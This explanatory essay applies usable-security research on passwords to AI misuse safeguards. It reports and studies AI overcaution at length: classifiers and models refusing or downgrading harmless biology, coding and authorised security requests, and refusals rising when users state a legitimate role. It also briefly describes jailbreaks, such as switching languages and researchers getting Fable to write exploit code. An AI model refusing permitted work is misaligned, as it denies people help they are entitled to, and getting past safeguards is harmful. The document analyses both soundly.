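# What usable security research teaches about AI refusals and safeguards

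## How security research came to see users as allies, and how AI safeguards work

Usable security is the branch of computer security research that studies how ordinary people deal with passwords, warnings and access rules, and why controls that seem sound in theory fail when people have to work with them. The field took shape around 2000, when researchers began asking employees why they broke security rules instead of assuming they were careless. Its findings are now relevant to AI safeguards, the measures AI developers use to stop or limit a model's help with a request. These safeguards sometimes turn away people who mean no harm.

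### The 1999 password study

Earlier research had established that people chose the shortest passwords they could and seldom changed them until somebody had broken in. The usual explanation was carelessness, which Adams and Sasse (1999) doubted in *Users Are Not the Enemy*. The study also had a practical motive, because a technology company, called "Organization A" in the article, had noticed how much it was paying to reset passwords. Sasse later placed the study at BT, the British telecoms company, in a set of slides titled *Designing for the Human Element in Security*.

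The two researchers put a questionnaire on the web and received 139 responses, about half from Organization A's employees and the rest from users in other organisations. They then held 30 in-depth interviews in Organization A and in a construction company, Organization B. They analysed the answers with grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build their categories from what people tell them. A study of this kind is useful for finding out why people do something, but less reliable for estimating how many people do it. For instance, half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, but a footnote adds that the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere between half and all.

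Organisations made passwords expire on a schedule so that a thief could not use a stolen one for long, but employees described habits that made their passwords less secure. One man said he had to write his password down because the system forced him to change it every month. Another blamed constant changes for "very simple choices" that a cracking program would break in seconds. Many people numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), but similar items interfere with one another in memory, so these were harder to recall and people wrote them down too. Adams and Sasse concluded that frequent forced changes lower the security of an organisation's passwords overall.

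That conclusion rests on what users reported. In *Transforming the “Weakest Link”*, Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich examined more data from BT and found that 13% of reported password problems came just after a change of PIN. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied how forced changes affect password strength.

Employees objected to passwords that did not fit their work, as well as ones that were hard to remember. Staff at Organization A wanted shared passwords for teamwork but were issued individual ones. Organization B used group passwords, even for personal email, and its staff wanted individual ones. Other employees did not know what they were defending against. One thought his wife's maiden name was a safe choice because a stranger would be unlikely to guess it. He did not know that cracking software tries lists of words and names.

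Most of these users did care about security when they could see a reason for it. Adams and Sasse found that staff in Organization B, where protection was poor and the threats were easy to see, handled their own passwords very well.

### The circle of distrust

From this material they drew a circle that keeps itself going:

1. A security department introduces a control that is hard to live with, such as a monthly change of password on every system.
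2. Employees find a way round it. Having to do so lowers their regard for the organisation's security rules in general, the sensible ones included.
3. The department sees the evasion and not the reason for it, and concludes that users are "inherently insecure".
4. It brings in a stricter control, which demands more effort, and employees evade that one too.

One employee described how bad the spiral could get. He said he could not remember his password, so he kept it on a note in his drawer, and since everyone knew about the note, he might as well stick it on the screen.

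BT's records allow a check on the third step. Security staff there wrongly believed that a few careless "repeat offenders", people who needed six or more resets a month, were driving up the number of resets. Sasse and colleagues went through six months of helpdesk logs and found that normal users accounted for 91.7% of resets. Of the calls from supposed repeat offenders, 30% came from temporary staff and had mostly administrative causes. A survey of 144 employees found that they had an average of 16 passwords each. Sasse and colleagues also claim that more than 90% of users could not cope, but the logs don't support this, because a share of resets is not a share of users.

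The military doctrine of "need-to-know" helped keep the two sides ignorant of each other. Under it, a security department tells users as little as possible, on the theory that a mechanism is easier to attack when more people know about it. Both companies had users create their own passwords but rarely told them what made a good one. Users also had to guess which information was sensitive, and they rated customer databases as less sensitive than personnel files. Organization A relied on individual passwords to make staff feel accountable, because the system could log who did what, but most staff had never considered that anyone might track them. The one user who had realized this borrowed colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that any blame would fall on those colleagues.

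Adams and Sasse wanted the need-to-know doctrine dropped. They argued that users who know nothing of the threats have no motive to be careful, and that a department that talks to users only to reprimand them never learns how they work, so it keeps building controls they cannot use. Defenders of the doctrine had a real worry that explanations would leak to attackers. Adams and Sasse responded by pointing to the damage users' ignorance was already doing, but they did not estimate how much an attacker would gain. Organization A took some of their advice. It ran a cracking program on its own staff's passwords and sent constructive suggestions to everyone whose password it broke.

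A research field grew up around such questions. Whitten and Tygar published "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" the same year, and the field later gained its own conference, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, along with textbooks and university courses. Researchers began to count the time that security rules take from users. Cormac Herley complained in 2009 that security people had been valuing that time at zero. Others documented how staff in hospitals and companies get round controls to finish their work. Sasse thought too many designers still treated people as components to control by policy, or put a nicer interface on a mechanism they should have reconsidered. She also pointed out that the idea of usable security was old. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must be easy to use and must stay safe even if the enemy stole the system, which is close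 to the reverse of need-to-know.

### What lies between a request and an answer

A chatbot user sees a text box and a reply. Several safeguards operate between the two, and any of them can stop a harmless request.

One safeguard is in the model itself. Developers train models to refuse, which means declining all or part of a request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the usual training as teaching the model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. This makes the safeguard brittle, because a person who hides a bad purpose inside an innocent-looking question can get a full answer. The paper's alternative, safe-completion, focuses on the model's output instead of the prompt. The model learns to help as much as it can within a safety limit, which may mean giving general information but leaving out details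 that someone could misuse.

Developers run classifiers around the model, which are separate automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Several companies offer ready-made classifiers, and *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) compared products such as Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's Moderation API. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a fairly full account of its own classifiers. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build the biology classifier for the Fable 5 model by writing rules that separate allowed content from safeguarded content, developing training data from those rules, and training a smaller AI system on that data.

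Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the conversation, and the decision to block depends on the output of both. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can be blocked because of text someone else wrote.

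When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. On Fable 5.1, a question about virology may go to Claude Opus 5, and a request for attack software may go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The original question is still in the conversation and may then trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including biology questions, so a customer can be charged for a harmless question that was refused.

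The help a user can get also depends on who they are. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. This is an example of trusted access, in which a developer loosens safeguards for users who have proved who they are and what they do.

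Finally, the developer can act against an account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists warnings for prompts that appear to break the usage policy, and bans for repeated violations or for signing up from an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, which affects even members whose own accounts are in good standing. The layers also affect one another. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards.

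### How safeguards go wrong

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or downgrades. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an example from June 2026, when asking "What is protein?" moved the writer to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer within days. Habitually refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. A false negative is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through. For example, a man who wants to read his former partner's messages might ask how to get back into "my old phone" and receive the steps.

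Both errors are hard to avoid because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both harmful and legitimate ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines likewise have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A classifier given only the question may have little evidence of the user's purpose.

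Some people also try to cause false negatives by jailbreaking a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak can be as simple as asking the question in another language, one of the tricks that *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) mentions.

Since no classifier sorts requests perfectly, a developer has to choose which way to err. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks as a precaution. Anthropic narrowed this margin in August 2026, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

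False positives are harder to count when a developer deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic's biology announcement counts those requests as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 reserves the term for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes them. Under that narrower definition, a developer could reduce its false positives just by declaring a wider margin. The broader definition is better for judging the burden on users, because a blocked harmless request affects the user the same way whether or not the block was intended. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines harmless and hostile users, but if hostile users are rare, most of those sessions were probably harmless.

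### Security research meets language models

Several researchers have applied ideas from security to language models. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* draws on the long contest between attackers and defenders, in which defenders patch each new attack separately. Staddon and Oprea, in *Better LLM Alignment by Empowering Humans to Safely Interact with LLMs*, start from the user. They note plenty of evidence on how to jailbreak a model and ongoing work on stronger guardrails, but little guidance for people with harmless questions on how to avoid triggering a guardrail by accident.

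Others have measured the effect on users. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied refusals of requests from people defending computer networks, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how users react to different styles of refusal. The forum post *LLM guardrails should have better customer service tuning* comes closest to the 1999 circle. It argues that excessive blocks teach people what to reveal and what to hide, until circumvention becomes normal and the guardrails lose their legitimacy. Its evidence is anecdotal. A US licensing office told the author to retake the driving test after hearing about ten years abroad, and the author walked out. But Adams and Sasse heard about the same mechanism in their interviews.

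### Whom the control protects

The comparison has a limit. A password protects the person who types it. If a thief gets into an employee's email, the employee suffers, along with colleagues and the company, whose interests the employee shares. Once the staff of Organization B saw the danger, they had their own reasons to be careful, which is why Adams and Sasse could propose treating users as partners.

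A misuse safeguard protects third parties from the user. The student whose question about protein goes to a weaker model gains nothing from the block, even if it is well explained. The block is meant to protect the possible victims of another user, who wants help with a weapon and may describe the work as ordinary research. This weakens the case against need-to-know, because an explanation of where a classifier draws its line would reach the attacker as well as the student. The consequences of a mistake are also different. A company may recover from a cracked password, whereas the harm Anthropic wanted to prevent when it blocked nearly all of biology would fall on people who never used the model.

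The contrast is imperfect. Workplace passwords protect customers' data as well as the employee's, and some refusals are meant to keep users from harming themselves. And some of the 1999 study's findings don't depend on users and the security department sharing an interest. When a control stops people from doing their jobs, they will still look for a way around it, and anyone who sees only the evasion may still mistake it for ill will. For example, a chemist who rewords a legitimate question four times to get an answer may look much the same in the logs as an attacker testing the classifier.

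## Why most blocked requests come from ordinary users

A blocked request in the logs is much more likely to have come from an ordinary user, such as a chemist, than from an attacker, because harmless requests vastly outnumber hostile ones. Even if a safeguard wrongly blocks only a small share of the harmless requests, those can outnumber the hostile requests it blocks.

### The effect of the base rate

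Three numbers determine what share of blocked requests are hostile. The base rate is the share of all requests that are hostile. The detection rate is the share of hostile requests that the safeguard blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile, a base rate of 0.01%. Its classifier blocks 95% of the hostile requests (95) and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones (9,999). Of the 10,094 requests it blocks, more than 99% are harmless.

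It is easy to expect the opposite. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and errs on 1% of harmless requests sounds trustworthy, and a security team might reasonably assume that whoever it blocks was probably up to something. But the 1% is a share of the harmless requests, and there are nearly a million of those. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

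hostile share of blocked requests = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table varies the invented numbers one at a time.

| Hostile requests per million | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Hostile requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Hostile share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
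| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Detecting every hostile request would hardly change the result. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would help far more, but about 91% of blocked requests would still be harmless. For at least half of the blocked requests to be hostile, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

The last row matters because the base rate differs by subject. Hostile requests are presumably more common among people asking for attack software than among people asking about protein, so a block is stronger evidence against a user who asked for attack software. Developers can't observe the true base rate directly because they can see requests but not the motives behind them. The calculation also treats every request as separate, although one determined attacker may send hundreds of variants. Still, the base rate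 would have to be very high, or the classifier extremely precise, for a typical blocked request to be more likely hostile than not.

### When it makes sense to block a harmless request

None of this proves that the classifier in the example is too strict. That depends on what the two kinds of error cost.

Let p be the probability that a particular request is hostile, c the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the harm that blocking a hostile one averts. If the developer allows the request, the expected cost is pH. If the developer blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p)c. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

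p > c / (c + H)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that blocking a harmless request costs the user $10 worth of time. If blocking a harmful one averts $990 of harm, the threshold is 1%, and the developer should allow any request less likely than that to be harmful. If it averts $10 million of harm, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The developer should then block even a request that is 99.999% likely to be harmless, because its one in 100,000 chance of being harmful is ten times the threshold.

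H is an average over all hostile requests, including the many that would come to nothing, so it can be high even if few of them end in disaster. It would be $10 million if one answered hostile request in 100,000 contributed to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A developer can therefore agree that nearly everyone it blocks is innocent and still keep blocking them.

The rule applies to each request at the margin, so a safeguard can be worth having and still be too strict. For example, a looser setting of the same classifier might catch 90 of the 100 hostile requests and wrongly block 1,000 harmless ones. Moving to the stricter setting would then catch five more hostile requests and block 8,999 more harmless ones, or about 1,800 for each extra hostile request caught. That is worthwhile only if H is more than 1,800 times c, regardless of the total harm averted by catching all 95.

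H is hard to estimate because there are few past catastrophes to base it on, and a large enough guess will justify almost any degree of strictness. At a threshold of one in a million, a developer who knew only the base rate of one in 10,000 would have to block every request. This doesn't happen because H depends on the request. An answer to "hello" gives an attacker nothing, so blocking it averts no harm. H is also close to zero when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

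The value of c can change too. A fallback to a weaker model harms the user less than a refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called a reply from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Under the threshold rule, however, making wrong blocks less harmful also justifies making more of them.

### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic had for some time used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow version because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with high-risk research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In effect, it was claiming that H had risen.

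Some evidence supported the second reason. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this virus as a carrier. Models of Fable's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic also ran an exercise for the system card in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had only a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, and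 there was no comparison group working without the model. But if an AI can replace rare expertise in defending a crop, it may also be able to do so in attacking one. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The other consideration was time. To launch sooner, Anthropic put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first and left their precision for later.

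The published test results reflect that order of priorities. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable's cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or more than 99%. The launch announcement's only figure for the classifiers' mistakes about harmless requests was less than 5% of sessions. Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that The Register asked the company to quantify refusals and got no immediate answer.

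Claburn collected complaints from the first two days. Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched him to a weaker model on the first turn of essentially every session. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" and the tool had read no files. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Silicon Canals listed mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms among the blocked topics. SC Media reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, that the model would not even read a blog post remotely related to cybersecurity.

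We can't tell from these complaints how often the classifier blocks ordinary requests. People post about ridiculous blocks, not ordinary answers, and Claburn cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, so even a tiny share of them would produce many complaints. The blocks were also inconsistent. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" triggered the classifier, but AIChief, reposting a report from The Verge, noted that Fable answered "what is cancer" and "what is DNA".

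The complaints help separate two kinds of false positive. Anthropic had chosen to block a broad subject that includes questions about prions, and a high enough H could justify that choice. Blocking "hello!" was an error, because no value of H justifies it.

### Cybersecurity and the July relaunch

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

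Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Blocking this behaviour therefore prevented little harm by itself. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and relaunched Fable on 1 July. It acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how many more.

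With the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data out of a victim's systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
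| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch in order to miss fewer high-risk requests, which can look like low-risk or benign ones.

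Anthropic had another reason for the margin, which the threshold rule leaves out because it treats each request separately. Many jailbreaks get an attacker only slightly past a classifier's boundary. If the boundary lies well inside harmless territory, a slight breach yields something harmless, such as help with a routine defensive task. Anthropic put the Amazon findings in this group. Blocking a harmless request near the boundary can therefore have some value even when its sender is almost certainly not hostile. The margin does, however, block programmers whose debugging happens to resemble an attack.

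Anthropic describes the activities in its high-risk category as part of security professionals' everyday work, and defenders regularly use even some techniques in the prohibited category. A penetration tester differs from a criminal in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a request may reveal neither. A better classifier can learn to tell debugging from hacking, but it can't tell an authorised hack from an unauthorised one if both users type the same thing. Most people blocked in the high-risk category could therefore be legitimate even if the classifier worked exactly as Anthropic intended. They would need a verification programme, rather than a better classifier, to get access.

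### How Anthropic narrowed the biology block

A developer can reduce false positives by moving the classifier's threshold, but this also lets through more hostile requests. Making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from hostile ones can reduce false positives without letting more attackers through.

Anthropic's update of 7 August 2026 did some of both. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to admit more harmless requests, which the company attributes to the classifier getting better at detecting small differences.

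After the change, users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The newly allowed questions were fairly easy to recognize as harmless from their wording. Wording alone was not enough to show that a virologist's request was harmless, and the same was true for a penetration tester's.

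An 85% reduction, like the fall in biology fallbacks, would not solve the base-rate problem in the invented example. It would cut the number of blocked requests from 10,094 to about 1,514. Even if the new classifier still caught all 95 hostile requests, they would make up only about 6% of the blocks. Anthropic did not say how many hostile requests the old and new versions each missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security, or by how much.

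The meaning of the 85% also shifted. In August it described biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities, because a researcher who asks only about virology counts toward the first but not the second.

The September announcement is similarly ambiguous about cybersecurity. Anthropic promises 60% fewer false positives in one place and around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic did not allow this for compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. The classifier can therefore use the type of code as evidence of intent, without the user having to supply any. Anthropic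 still kept a wide safety margin and expected the classifiers to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

By then, wrong blocks were hurting Anthropic too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### A small rate for a heavy user

An error rate means little unless readers know whether it is per request, per session or per user. The rate per request is the share of messages that a safeguard flags. The rate per session is the share of conversations or working sessions with at least one flag, and the rate per user is the share of people who get at least one flag in a given period. The same classifier can have a tiny rate per request and a very large rate per user.

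If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and each request carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false positive in n requests is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. Someone who sends ten harmless requests a month has a 1% chance of being flagged that month. The chance is 18% for someone who sends 200, and 86% for a programmer whose tools send 2,000. A developer could accurately report that 99.9% of harmless requests go through even though most of its heaviest users are blocked at least once in a given month.

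Anthropic's launch figure was a rate per session. If each session contained 20 requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or one in 390. At the 5% rate, a person who opened ten sessions a week would have a 40% chance of at least one fallback each week. These conversions are only illustrations, because sessions vary greatly in length.

The detection rate also depends on whether we count attempts or turns. In the ExploitBench test, the classifiers flagged nearly every attempt, but only after an average of 27 turns. Classifiers can therefore have a high detection rate per attempt and still let most of the early steps through.

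Some flags also disrupt more than others. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays with the weaker model after a fallback, so a flag on the second message can affect the next thirty. Software that connects to Fable directly gets no fallback by default, according to Anthropic. The request fails, and the software's developer has to arrange for another model to take over.

The least realistic assumption in these calculations is that everyone runs the same risk. Flags cluster around certain subjects and so around certain people. An average of 5% of sessions could mean that every user loses one session in 20, or that a tenth of users lose half of theirs and nobody else loses any. Famulare, who works on disease, reported fallbacks in essentially all of his sessions while the average was below 5%. Independent testers found the same unevenness. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* charts how often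 Fable fell back to another model on different tests, and the rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%.

A safeguard's effects can be highly concentrated in a few organisations. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic predicted that a safeguard against rival AI development, which worked without notifying the user, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

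## Why explaining a legitimate purpose can make a refusal more likely

A penetration tester's request can look like a criminal's, so the tester may explain that the work is authorised. Some models refuse more often when given this kind of explanation. The best-known evidence comes from a student competition and is weaker than its headline figures make it look, though later experiments on other models partly support the finding.

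### A competition where every user was a defender

Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams keep a network running while professional hackers attack it. The students had the organisers' permission to do this work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

The requests went to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Software searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or a mention of ethical guidelines. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests. Claude refused 19.5% of the requests it received, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

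| Group of requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| With an attack word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Requests with a sign of authorisation, after its removal | 13.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
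| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means closing weaknesses in a system's settings before anyone exploits them. It is among the most defensive kinds of security work, but it had the highest refusal rate. Log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with hacking, had no refusals.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. This effect disappeared when the student also used an attack-related word or said they were authorised.

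### Why a model might distrust an explanation

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why claiming authorisation could make a refusal more likely. A justification may confirm that the request is sensitive, since people rarely explain that they have permission to do something harmless. Or the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often pose as security researchers.

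The researchers did not test these explanations against each other, but they examined what refused requests had in common. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then trained one program to predict refusals from the embeddings and another from the attack words and signs of authorisation. They scored each program by how reliably it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program using embeddings scored 0.827, and the other scored 0.572.

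The keywords predicted refusals poorly, partly because they were rare. The published percentages imply that only about 36 of the 291 refused requests contained an attack word, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have had some other trigger. Refused requests also clustered by meaning. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered request.

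Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a region of meaning close to harmful content, and that defenders' questions fall inside it. This conclusion fits the data better than their summary, which attributes the refusals to surface-level cues in the wording. However, an embedding mixes subject, tone and vocabulary, so the analysis can't show which of these the models reacted to.

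### How much the competition data can support

The result about authorisation rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that only 100 to 150 of the 2,390 requests contained a sign of authorisation, and that removing it eliminated about ten refusals. The study's most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation, appears to come from ten requests.

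The signs are also a loose measure because they include "pentest", "our network" and "competition", which a student could use without claiming anyone's permission. In the paper's one full example, a student asked for a tool that would try default passwords across a network, to train competitors. Llama refused, but it complied with a version that said "challenge" instead of "competition" and no longer mentioned training others. Neither version said that the network's owner had agreed.

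Most of the comparisons are observational. Students who mention authorisation may do so because their requests are riskier, which would raise their refusal rate even if the models ignored the statement. The rewriting experiment should remove this problem because it compares the same tasks, but the paper describes rewriting requests that the models had refused. If the researchers did not also resubmit the answered requests, the refusal rate could not rise, and it could fall even if rewriting had no effect, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it on the next attempt. The paper doesn't report resubmitting the original requests unchanged to see how many refusals would have disappeared anyway.

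The software probably overcounted refusals as well. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the software found them in 50%. Both figures are far above 12.2%, so the 200 answers can't have been typical of the whole set. The researchers call their refusal rates upper bounds.

### What newer models do

Refusals of plainly harmless security questions have become rare, at least in one test. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real questions from an online security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. In a subset of questions with a clear legitimate purpose, the models answered 199 of 200 in full. When the purpose or authorisation was unclear, they answered 75.3% in full and most of the rest in part. Defenders still encounter refusals in practice. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*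 mentions a model that refused to analyse forensic data while the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a breach in July 2026.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested, in criminal law, whether adding an explanation changes the answer. Yang and colleagues did not test this. Courts and law firms often run small models on their own computers to keep case files confidential, and guides to using AI advise people to begin by stating their role. The researchers gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests that touched on subjects such as violence and sex, once alone and once after an introduction such as "I am a defense lawyer". The requests were identical in both versions, so the result could not be due to some requests being riskier than others.

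Three of the four models refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role, with increases of twofold to twentyfold. Claiming to work for a supreme court generally increased refusals more than claiming to be a lawyer. The fourth model, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything in either case.

A repeat of the test used 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme court introduction and 69.0% with it. For Apertus, a Swiss model, the rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. The introduction had affected Gemma 4's refusals in the first test, but the model refused almost none of the court texts with or without it.

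These results also bear on the two explanations from the competition study. Gemma and Apertus refused more requests after a polite claim of authority than after a jailbreak, a text telling the model that the usual restrictions did not apply. If they had refused only because the lawyer's message resembled a jailbreak, the actual jailbreak should have led to at least as many refusals. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a jailbreak also pushes a model towards complying.

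Another possibility is that any personal introduction makes some models more cautious. Kucherenko and colleagues did not test a neutral introduction, but *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) did. The introduction described a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. It included no claim to authority and was unrelated to the tasks. When it was added before harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score for completing them fell from 62.3% to 55.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 59.5% to 50.7%. Refusals of harmless tasks also increased.

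Context affects some models more than others. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same questions about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. In a smaller test, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This changed refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three other companies' models. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's refusals came from safeguards around the model. If such a safeguard ignores context, an explanation may have no effect.

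Refusals can even depend on details irrelevant to safety. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one version of this harmless task, the model's safeguards refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first.

### What an unverifiable claim is worth

Developers have good reason not to take users at their word, because an attacker can type "I have permission" as easily as a defender can. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an investigation of how attackers use AI, found that models often complied after only a simple claim of this kind. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that an AI agent has no reliable way to check such a claim, and asking for documents doesn't solve the problem because people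 can forge them.

This is a strong argument against relaxing a safeguard when a user claims permission. It does not follow that the safeguard should become stricter. What matters is whether hostile users make the claim more often than harmless ones:

odds of hostility after the claim = odds before × (share of hostile requests with the claim ÷ share of harmless requests with the claim)

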